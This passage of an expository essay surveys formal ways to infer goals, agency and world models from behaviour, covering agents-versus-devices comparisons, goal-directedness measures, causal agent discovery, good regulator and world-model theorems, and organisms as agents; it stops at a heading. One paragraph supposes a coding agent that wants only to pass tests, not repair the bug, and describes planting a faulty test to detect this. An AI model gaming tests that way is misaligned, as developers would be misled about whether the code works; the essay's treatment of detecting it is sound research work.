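Suppose that a creature lives on a line, with food to its right, and an observer sees it take ten steps to the right. On the goal hypothesis, the creature wants the food and each step goes towards it with probability 0.9, which leaves some room for error. On the random hypothesis, each step is equally likely to go either way. If the steps are independent, the two hypotheses give the observed path these probabilities:

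- goal: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- random device: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The ratio is 1.8¹⁰, so the evidence favours the goal-based explanation by about 357 to 1. An observer who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 99.7% confident in the goal-based one.

She has forgotten a third possibility, a device that moves right with probability 0.9 wherever the food is. This also gives the path a probability of 0.9¹⁰. Watching more steps won't distinguish it from the goal hypothesis while the food stays on the right, because both give every step the same probability. But she can move the food to the creature's left. If the next ten steps go left, their probability is 0.9¹⁰ under the goal hypothesis and 0.1¹⁰ under the device hypothesis. The odds are then about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of the goal.

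She has learned from moving the food that the creature is organised so that the food's position affects which way it steps, but she hasn't learned how. A device that steps in whichever direction the smell grows stronger, with the same error rate, fits all twenty steps as well as the goal does. She could next put the food behind a glass wall, where a creature following the smell would get stuck. If the creature went around the wall, she could rule out that device, but not one with an added rule for walls. A lookup table can also match any behaviour.

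### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. They describe a device directly, by a rule that gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. They describe an agent by the function it optimises, from which an observer has to work out its actions. The method has three steps:

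1. List the possible devices, give each a prior weight, and take the weighted average of the probabilities they give to the observed outputs. Call this M_d.
2. List the possible goals and work out the best actions for each. Suppose that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake otherwise. Averaging over goals and error rates gives M_g.
3. Treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

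P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

When several actions are equally good, the agent divides its probability evenly between them. Under a goal that gives zero reward everywhere, all four directions are equally good, so each gets a probability of 1/4. That goal is consistent with every path but predicts none better than chance. To guard against goals tailored to fit the observed path, the prior can penalise complexity by giving a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight of 2^−ℓ.

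Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agents they considered had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The devices responded only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, and a device can respond to each with one of four moves, so there are about 10¹⁴ rules, before allowing for errors. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to a path. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 7 corresponds to odds of about 1,100 to 1.

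| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
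| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, narrowly |

A short rule predicts the triangle in the second row much better than any goal on the list, though an onlooker might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. In the fourth row, the agent description predicts the movement better despite the detour, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. The method only compares the two descriptions, so in the last row it gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, although both descriptions predict it badly.

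The verdicts depend on which agents and devices are on the lists. The agent description wins in the fifth row only because the researchers included agents that change goals. When they required a single goal throughout, its score was 92.1 and the device description won. If the list of devices includes every program that a computer can run, some of the devices are planners, and treating an agent as a device adds only the fixed number of bits needed to describe a planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest limiting this by penalising programs that take a long time to run. They call their definition relative because the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge.

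They tested only small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out before trying a related method in more complex environments. But one of their informal examples shows that the result reveals little about how a system is organised. The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal is simply to win. The intentional stance therefore suits it very well, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. With search switched back on, the system looks ahead, but the same goal still describes it.

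### Goal-directedness as a quantity

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, without the comparison with devices. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is the randomness of a policy.

In one example of how to calculate MEG, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which. The researcher starts with a causal model in which the position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. She picks the move as the decision and getting the cheese as the target, scored +1 for success and −1 for failure. For every possible level of skill, she then finds the most random policy that achieves it, so that she assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its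 goal and its skill. MEG is the accuracy of whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best, minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's move is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also reaches 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident.

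A system scores zero for any goal it can't influence. It also scores zero for the goal of zero reward everywhere, since the most random policy for that goal is a random guess. To exclude goals tailored to a system's behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues let the researcher define goals over outcomes and leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise, anything that behaves predictably would score the maximum for the goal of doing whatever it does. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

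In one experiment, researchers calculated the best policy for crossing a windy grid to a goal next to a cliff, then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the stated goal fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. The score stayed high when they searched for whichever goal best predicted the policy, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only ones.

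MEG measures behaviour only in the circumstances that occur. A mouse that always turns right scores the full 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, but zero if the cheese is equally often on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a small difference leads them into different surroundings. Intervening on the system's environment, as in a causal definition of agents, might separate real goals from accidental ones. They also think examining a system's mechanism could in principle reveal its goals more robustly than observing its behaviour, but that reverse-engineering neural networks is still too hard.

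### Why almost anything can have a goal

Each of these methods avoids triviality by restricting the goals an observer may ascribe to a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) drops this restriction. The paper describes a system only by its outward behaviour, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. It then pairs the system with an imagined environment in which a success signal, which the system cannot observe, may occur at any step. If no other behaviour would have a better chance of at least one success, an observer may treat the system as an ideally rational agent that believes it is in that environment and wants that success.

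Every system has some reading of this kind, even if it is a trivial one. If a system is deterministic, meaning that each history leads to exactly one action, there is even an environment for which its behaviour is uniquely the best, because any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. If a system sometimes chooses at random, its behaviour can't be uniquely the best, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do equally well. The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the detailed proofs.

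McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that optimal pursuit of some goal isn't a distinctive feature that an observer could look for in behaviour. They present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, whose method tries to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. The results on the grid still stand, since they depend on a short list of goals fixed in advance, but the method needs such a list, or a prior that favours simple goals, to make the distinction. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework provides no way to judge which of the many permissible readings is better.

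The beliefs an observer ascribes to a system can also differ from the ones she would hold herself. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step. It enters room X if it succeeds and room Y if it fails, but it can't tell the rooms apart. To succeed at the next step, it must take action A in room X or action B in room Y. An observer would think there is a 90% chance that the system is in X. But a system that needs only one success should choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet. It therefore behaves as if it were certain of being in Y.

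### Looking for beliefs inside the system

Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces predictive success with consistency and, unlike the others, takes internal states into account. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly but receives signals that depend on it. Its rewards depend on both the hidden state and the agent's actions. The ideal solver keeps a probability for each hidden state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each signal, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

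Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose inner workings are known and try to interpret its internal states as beliefs of this kind. The interpretation must meet two conditions. Whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief for the new state must be the result of updating the old belief by Bayes' rule. In every state, the machine's output must also be the best action given the belief for that state.

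Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. They read m as the machine's belief that the first of two hidden states is the actual one. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m = 0, which they read as certainty that the second hidden state is the actual one. The machine then takes action 1, which makes the two hidden states equally likely in the problem they use to interpret it. Next, the machine receives signal 1, which has a probability of 1/5 in the first state and 3/5 in the second. Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine instead computes 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, which is also 0.25 for m = 0. Because this is above 0.1188, it takes action 2 next.

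The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation, and the machine's supposed beliefs can be false as long as they change consistently. This requirement is stricter than fitting behaviour because it constrains how internal states follow one another, but it still allows trivial interpretations. For any deterministic machine, an observer can treat the hidden state as a copy of the machine's own state and reward whatever output the machine gives there, so that both conditions hold automatically. The table-driven robot can also pass, with a sensible goal, if it copies an ideal solver, because each stored history can be read as the belief the solver would have after that history. Biehl and Virgo call the pair of a machine and a problem an "agent", so the same machine can belong to many agents.

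### What prediction says about three of the cases

An observer who can use a goal to predict a system's behaviour in varied circumstances can rule out some kinds of internal organisation. If a creature follows its food around, for example, information about the food must reach whatever controls the creature's movement. But the observer can't tell from these predictions whether the information passes through a map, a reflex or a neural network that never looks ahead, because all of these can produce the same behaviour.

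The behavioural criteria disagree about the thermostat. Dennett counts it as a modest intentional system. Orseau and colleagues, following him, consider it a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. MEG, however, doesn't compare goals with simple rules. In a model where the room is either cold or warm enough, a thermostat that always responds correctly scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A heating timer scores just as well as long as the weather follows the forecast.

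For the bacterium, the answer depends on what the observer wants to predict. To predict where a population of bacteria will gather, she only needs to know that they seek food. The goal is less useful for predicting the path of one bacterium. A rational swimmer that knew where the food was would head straight for it, but a bacterium keeps tumbling. Its simple rule for when to tumble predicts the path better, and takes hardly longer to state than the goal. The bacterium would still get a positive MEG score for moving towards food, since its choices between running and tumbling are better than random.

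The coding agent is the best candidate of the three. Nobody can predict its edits by tracing billions of weights, but a developer who assumes that it wants the tests to pass can often predict that it will reopen a file after a failure. She may have the wrong goal, though, because an agent that wants to repair the bug and one that wants only to pass the tests may behave identically as long as the tests are good. To tell them apart, she can include a faulty test that only broken code would pass, which serves the same purpose as moving the creature's food. If the agent leaves the code correct and reports the faulty test, she has evidence that it wants to repair the bug. She still doesn't know whether the model planned before its first edit or chose each step from the transcript without a plan.

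## What adaptive behaviour implies about internal structure

An observer can change a system's surroundings and watch how it responds, for example by moving a creature's food or planting a faulty test for a coding agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this kind of experiment, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

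Methods that consider only what a system actually does have trouble distinguishing a rock that blocks a pipe from an agent whose goal is to block it, because both do the same thing. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. They add that the comparison works badly for a system with very few possible behaviours. If a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, describing its goal can't be shorter than describing the choice.

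### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse can't see which. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

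pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. The graph would be the same for a wind-up toy that always goes right. To distinguish the mouse from the toy, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the value of p, the mechanism for the cheese is the value of q, and the mechanism for the choice is the rule the mouse follows, currently "go right".

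An experimenter can now change one mechanism and see whether another changes in response. If she puts the cheese on the left in nine trials out of ten, so that q = 0.1, choosing right gives the mouse a 0.30 chance of cheese and choosing left gives it 0.70. Given time to learn this, the mouse goes left. It also learns to go left if she keeps the original odds for the cheese and makes the floor so slippery that p = 0.25. The toy goes right whatever she does. The mouse's graph therefore has arrows from the mechanisms for position and cheese to the mechanism for choice, which the toy's graph lacks. The changes have to last for many trials, because a mouse can't adapt its rule to a single trial with the cheese in an unusual place.

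She can also find out what the mouse is after by tossing a coin to decide whether it gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to changes in q can't be explained as a means to something further, because the cheese doesn't lead to anything else in the graph. As a check, she can disconnect the mouse's choice from its position. If the mouse still changed its rule whenever q changed, it wouldn't be doing so because of what its choice brings about.

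The general procedure has three steps:

1. Hold every variable fixed except two, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other changes. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, repeat the experiment with the relevant effects cut off, to see whether the response is to something valued for its own sake.
3. If it is, label the variable that adapts a decision and the variable it adapts to a utility. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

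Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph if five assumptions hold, including that agents choose the best rule after every change and never switch rules without a reason. The proof therefore covers only ideal agents. A real mouse that learned too slowly to respond during the experiment would look like the toy.

### Fixed devices and their makers

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. A program trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to earn more reward, generally isn't an agent either, because its rule is frozen after training.

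Both verdicts change if the system includes the process that made the device. Designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, and training in a different environment would have produced a different rule. Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat together with its creation process is therefore an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

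The history does explain why the thermostat heats a cold room instead of a warm one, and Dretske's structuring explanations are meant to explain this kind of fact. But the people who design thermostats are agents, so almost any device would pass the test when combined with its designers. A doorstop with its maker would pass, because the maker would have cut a bigger wedge for a heavier door. Even the rock in the pipe would pass if a plumber chose it. And if two thermostats were physically identical, but one was designed and the other came together by accident in a scrapyard, only the designed one would be part of an agent. To understand how a thing is organised now, we should count the process that created it only if that process is still running and can still change it. A robot that keeps training on its own experience would then qualify, while one that left the factory with a fixed rule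 would not.

What adaptive behaviour implies about a system's internal structure depends largely on how long the system has to adapt. If swimming towards a familiar chemical began to lead bacteria into poison, each bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards the chemical, and only the lineage would adapt, as natural selection changed this behaviour over many generations.

A coding agent can adapt much faster. Its model's weights stay fixed while it works, but if a command that used to save files starts deleting them, and the program's output shows this, the model may stop using the command. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how "policy" is defined. If a policy is a rule for a single trial, the mouse and the coding agent both change theirs. But neither ever changes policy if a policy gives an action for every possible history, because the history already includes the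 evidence that the world has changed. A lookup table with an entry for every history of trials could therefore copy the mouse's behaviour and pass the test. As with the creature that followed its food, passing shows only that the relevant information, here about the effects of actions, reaches whatever controls the system's choices.

### The good regulator theorem

Success may reveal more about a system's internal structure than adaptation does. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that it does in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, and thought the theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" for engineers. They also thought neurologists could use it to decide what to look for, because a brain that successfully and efficiently regulates its owner's survival would have to learn by forming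 models of its environment.

In their setup, an event S in the system and a response R by the regulator jointly determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). The events have fixed probabilities, and the regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event. The regulator is optimal if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

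Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. She can reach exactly that temperature with either a gas or an electric heater on cold days, and by opening the vents on hot days. If she tosses a coin to choose a heater, she is still an optimal regulator, but the coin is unnecessary. Without it, she follows a fixed rule, such as using the gas heater on cold days and opening the vents on hot days. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always has a rule of this form, a mapping h: S → R that gives one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its responses are the system's events passed through this mapping.

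To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes turns the same event into outcome z₁ and sometimes into z₂. It could shift some probability towards whichever of the two is already more common overall, which would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator has already minimised that entropy, so all its responses to a given event must have the same outcome, as the gas and electric heaters do. It can therefore keep one response per event and drop the others without changing the outcome.

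Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators, the needlessly complicated ones, are not models in their sense, so their title overstates the result. A bigger problem is that their notion of a model includes any mapping from events to responses. If the greenhouse is insulated so well that it stays at 20 degrees by itself, "do nothing, whatever the weather" is an optimal rule, and it would count as a model of the weather. Even the rule about gas and vents can't be used to predict the weather, since it contains no information about how common cold days are or what tends to follow them. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee successful regulation, since a greenhouse that is always at minus five has an entropy of zero but is too cold for its plants to survive.

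The regulator's rule also doesn't determine its inner workings. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) points out that the proof shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first reconstructs the system's state and then responds to it. It need not actually reconstruct anything. If the gardener's cat came indoors on every cold day and no others, the gardener could regulate the greenhouse perfectly by watching the cat. johnswentworth proposes a modified theorem with a condition under which the simplest optimal regulator must build an internal model.

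### Good decisions in changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, began with a much stronger premise, that an agent continues to make good decisions after many different changes to its environment. They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. Their main premises are:

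- the agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, which affects its utility but not the environment;
- no single rule for deciding is best under all the probabilities the environment might have;
- a change can set any variable to a fixed value, or transform its value without regard to the other variables, and can happen with any probability;
- the agent knows which change has happened but has no chance to retrain;
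- after every such change, its expected utility is within δ of the best possible.

They conclude that, for almost all such environments, the agent's policy determines an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

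The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine an agent that scores a point for correctly guessing, without looking, whether a lawn is wet. An experimenter leaves the sprinkler on every day and tells the agent that somebody will dry the lawn on a randomly chosen fraction m of days. If the lawn would otherwise be wet with probability θ, it is now wet with probability (1 − m)θ. The best guess changes from "wet" to "dry" when this falls to a half. If the agent changes its guess at m = 0.375, then

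θ = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

Next, she keeps the sprinkler off and tells the agent that somebody will wet the lawn on a fraction m of days. The probability of a wet lawn is now m + (1 − m)θ, where θ is the probability that the lawn is wet when the sprinkler is off and nobody wets it. If the agent's guess changes from "dry" to "wet" at m = 0.375 again, θ must be 0.2. She has then learned from the guesses alone that the sprinkler raises the chance of a wet lawn from 0.2 to 0.8.

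An agent that knew only that sprinklers and wet lawns tend to go together could not have guessed so well in both experiments, because the correlation doesn't show which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep judging their risks well without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. The theorem also shows the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes, so the two kinds of knowledge are equivalent.

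The theorem does support inferring knowledge from competence, but its premises fit a forecaster better than most agents. It assumes that the decision can't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner or anything else whose actions change what it senses next. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction. The theorem also requires good decisions after changes to any variable in the environment. This is a demanding condition, though they expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge too.

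### Long goals and the models they require

The next theorem does cover agents that act on their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. Each of these is the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change;
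- the agent observes the whole state, and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal;
- people can give the agent goals that consist of subgoals in a certain order, or a choice between several such sequences;
- for every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

"Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has three subgoals, so its depth is 3. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works, how it learned, or whether its preferences are consistent. If n is greater than 1, anyone who knows its policy can estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

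√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action works half the time, so P = 0.5. If the agent does as well as possible on goals of depth up to 51, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it maintains that rate on goals of depth up to 501. Competence at long tasks can therefore make up for frequent failure. But the bound is loose for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the first agent's error could be as much as 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent need not know about the event at all.

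The proof again uses the point where the agent switches, this time between two goals. For example, a robot pushes a sticky door ten times, returning to its starting place after each push. It can aim for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times. If the two options begin with different actions, the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen. The second option is nearly certain to succeed when r is 0 and impossible when r is 10, so a competent robot must switch to the first at some value of r. If the door opens with probability 0.7 on each push, it will open more than six times with probability 0.65, but more than seven times with probability only 0.38. The robot therefore switches at r = 7. From this, an observer can infer that the door's probability of opening on each push is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range. If the robot is not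 quite optimal, it may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state next, but not how likely. If pushing a door works more often than pulling it, the agent should push, whether pushing works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Even if the agent is optimal for every such goal, we can't infer a useful bound on any transition probability from its policy. A world model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps, because the agent then has to weigh one uncertain sequence against another.

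In an experiment, researchers trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last premise. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

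The two theorems require an agent to have different amounts of knowledge. Suppose the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer always change together. An agent that pursues many goals in this room can plan well without knowing which causes the other. If somebody holds a match to the thermometer, an agent that doesn't know this may act as if the whole room were hot. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. They leave open what an agent must know if it can't observe the whole state. Researchers use selection theorems to infer features of a system from its success, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) deals with such theorems for decisions made under uncertainty.

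### Whether the model is a part

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a loop of perception and action without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues take their theorem to rule out any "model-free" path to general agents. Both could be right, because Brooks was writing about a machine's internal workings, while the theorem concerns the information in an agent's policy.

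The straight-line distances between towns determine where the towns lie relative to one another, though the whole layout could be rotated or reflected. Anyone with a ruler and compasses could draw the map from a table that lists only these distances. In the same way, a set of good responses to enough different goals determines the transition probabilities, even if no component stores them. By this standard, a large enough lookup table that always chose well would contain a world model, spread across its entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

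For the same reason, we can infer little from the theorem about how the agent's parts depend on one another. The procedure for extracting the transition probabilities depends only on what an agent would do, so it would give the same answer for the planning robot and its table-driven copy, even though only the planner bases all its choices on a single map.

### A thermostat's beliefs

Artificial life researchers have built many simple robots that do their tasks with apparently no model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can still interpret every successful regulator as having a model, although the model may be trivial. The theorem doesn't require the agent to see the whole environment or pursue more than one goal.

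Suppose that a room warms by one degree a minute while the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. A thermostat turns the heating off when it senses 21 degrees, turns it on when it senses 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. The aim is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. Consider these four combinations of heating and temperature:

- on, 19
- on, 20
- off, 21
- off, 20

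Each combination of thermostat state and room temperature on the list leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first, so the thermostat and the room never leave the list once they are on it. Every temperature on the list is acceptable. Virgo and colleagues call such a list a regulating set, and they define a good regulator as an agent that has at least one.

An observer can use the list to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. While the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and while it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. If the heating is on and the room is at 19 or 20, a minute later the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat then senses 21 degrees, it turns the heating off and changes its belief to "20 or 21", which includes the true temperature. If it doesn't sense 21, the room must be at 20, but the thermostat keeps the less precise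 belief "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, as long as it never rules out a possibility that its earlier belief and the new signal leave open.

Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator of an environment exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way, are consistent in at least one of its states, and always imply that its goal is met. Each of these conditions restates a condition on the regulating set, R. The belief attributed to the agent in state x is {y : (x, y) ∈ R}, the set of all environment states that R pairs with x. The beliefs update correctly because the system never leaves R, and they imply that the goal is met because R contains only acceptable combinations.

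The proof is easy because a belief of this kind requires so little. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can say that it always believes the door is in one of the states where it stays open, and that this belief never changes. A detective eliminating suspects also has beliefs in this sense, but hers change with the evidence and depend on what has happened to her. Virgo and colleagues think the important difference is how closely a system's states are intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a way to measure this.

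The interpretation isn't unique either. If the thermostat could also regulate a fish tank, an observer could interpret it as having a model of the tank, even if it has never been near one. A more abstract paper, *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), applies the theorem to observers within hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join several points.

### Boundaries, materials and survival

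All these theorems start with an agent already separated from its environment. The discovery procedure does group decisions into agents, but its groups don't always match the boundaries people would draw. If a person and a household robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. They also consider a learning program made up of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward. A detailed graph of it contains two agents and a coarser graph contains one, and they accept both as accurate.

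The results depend on probabilities and responses, so what a system is made of makes no difference. They would apply equally to a company's pricing committee and a program that sets the same prices as the committee in all conditions, even though the committee consists of people who can argue and resign.

The theorems also don't require a system to maintain itself. Richens and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes a world in which the agent can die, if being dead counts as a state. Virgo and colleagues come closer to describing self-maintenance, because their theorem also covers systems that regulate their own internal state, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. They suggest that the acceptable states might be all those in which the system still exists, but leave the mathematics of how an organism maintains its organisation to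 others. Their definition would also need adjusting for this purpose, because it requires a good regulator to stay in the acceptable states forever. This would rule out a bacterium that eventually starves but include a candle flame with endless wax in perfectly still air.

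## Organisms as agents: a fact or a useful fiction

Theorems about good regulators cover thermostats as well as bacteria, but many biologists who call organisms agents want to say how bacteria differ from thermostats. Others use the word only to help work out why an animal behaves as it does. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes these uses in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), calling the first a thesis that organisms really are agents and the second a heuristic of treating them as agents, whether or not they are, in order to understand them.

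Someone could accept the thesis that organisms are agents without accepting the heuristic of treating them as agents, or the reverse. The thesis is about what organisms do now, so it would apply straight away to a bacterium that chemists built from scratch, if it swam and fed. The heuristic works because natural selection has tended to leave organisms that behave as a sensible agent would in their place. That reason would not cover the chemists' bacterium, which would have no ancestors.

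### The trouble with cells and organs

Defenders of the thesis that organisms are agents have to say which concept of agent they mean. The minimal concept is too weak, because even a beating heart satisfies it. Bacteria have no beliefs, so the intentional concept is too strong. Economists define a rational agent by the consistency of its choices, which isn't what most defenders have in mind. Okasha thinks their concept is closest to the intelligent agent of AI, which senses its surroundings and responds flexibly, often in pursuit of a goal.

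Nearly every organism fits the concept of an intelligent agent, but so do immune systems and individual cells, so the concept doesn't distinguish a dog from its own immune system. Okasha suggests that the missing ingredient is autonomy, in the sense of the independence of a self-maintaining whole rather than an ability to work unsupervised. The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who have developed this idea at length, treat agency as one component of autonomy. The philosopher Tyler Burge wants a concept of agency that by itself covers organisms and excludes their subsystems. Okasha allows that there may be such a concept, but none of the four existing ones does this.

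### The maximising bird

The heuristic also comes in more than one version. A biologist might explain why a female rat kills a malformed pup by saying that the rat knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. This is Dennett's intentional stance. The biologist Alan Grafen uses the economists' concept instead. He describes an organism as an agent with a problem to solve:

choose x from X to maximise f(x)

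Here X is the set of phenotypes (bodily features or behaviours) available to the organism, x is the one it has, and f is a measure of its fitness. Grafen argues that, for a suitable f, natural selection leads organisms to solve this problem under many conditions.

Suppose a bird can lay between one and nine eggs. The chicks share a limited supply of food, so each survives with probability 1 − n/10, where n is the number of eggs. The expected number of survivors is n(1 − n/10), which is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five and 2.4 for six. A biologist who treats the bird as an agent trying to raise as many chicks as possible therefore predicts five eggs. The bird needn't count its eggs for this prediction to hold, because if clutch size is heritable, birds that laid five will have left the most descendants.

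The right f is less obvious when animals affect their relatives. If the bird gives up one chick of her own to help her full sister raise three more, she has fewer offspring. But her inclusive fitness also counts effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. Full sisters are related by a half, so her inclusive fitness changes by −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. One of Grafen's results is that f must be inclusive fitness wherever organisms interact socially.

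We learn almost nothing about how a bird works from correctly predicting that she will lay five eggs. She might stop laying when the nest feels full, or her body might produce five eggs however the nest feels. Failed predictions can be more informative. DiFrisco and Gawne point out in *Biological agency* (2025) that some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. An insect that chose the best site for its offspring would avoid the car. These insects must be responding to some feature that cars share with ponds, and a biologist who had only watched them at ponds could easily have missed this.

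### The realist case

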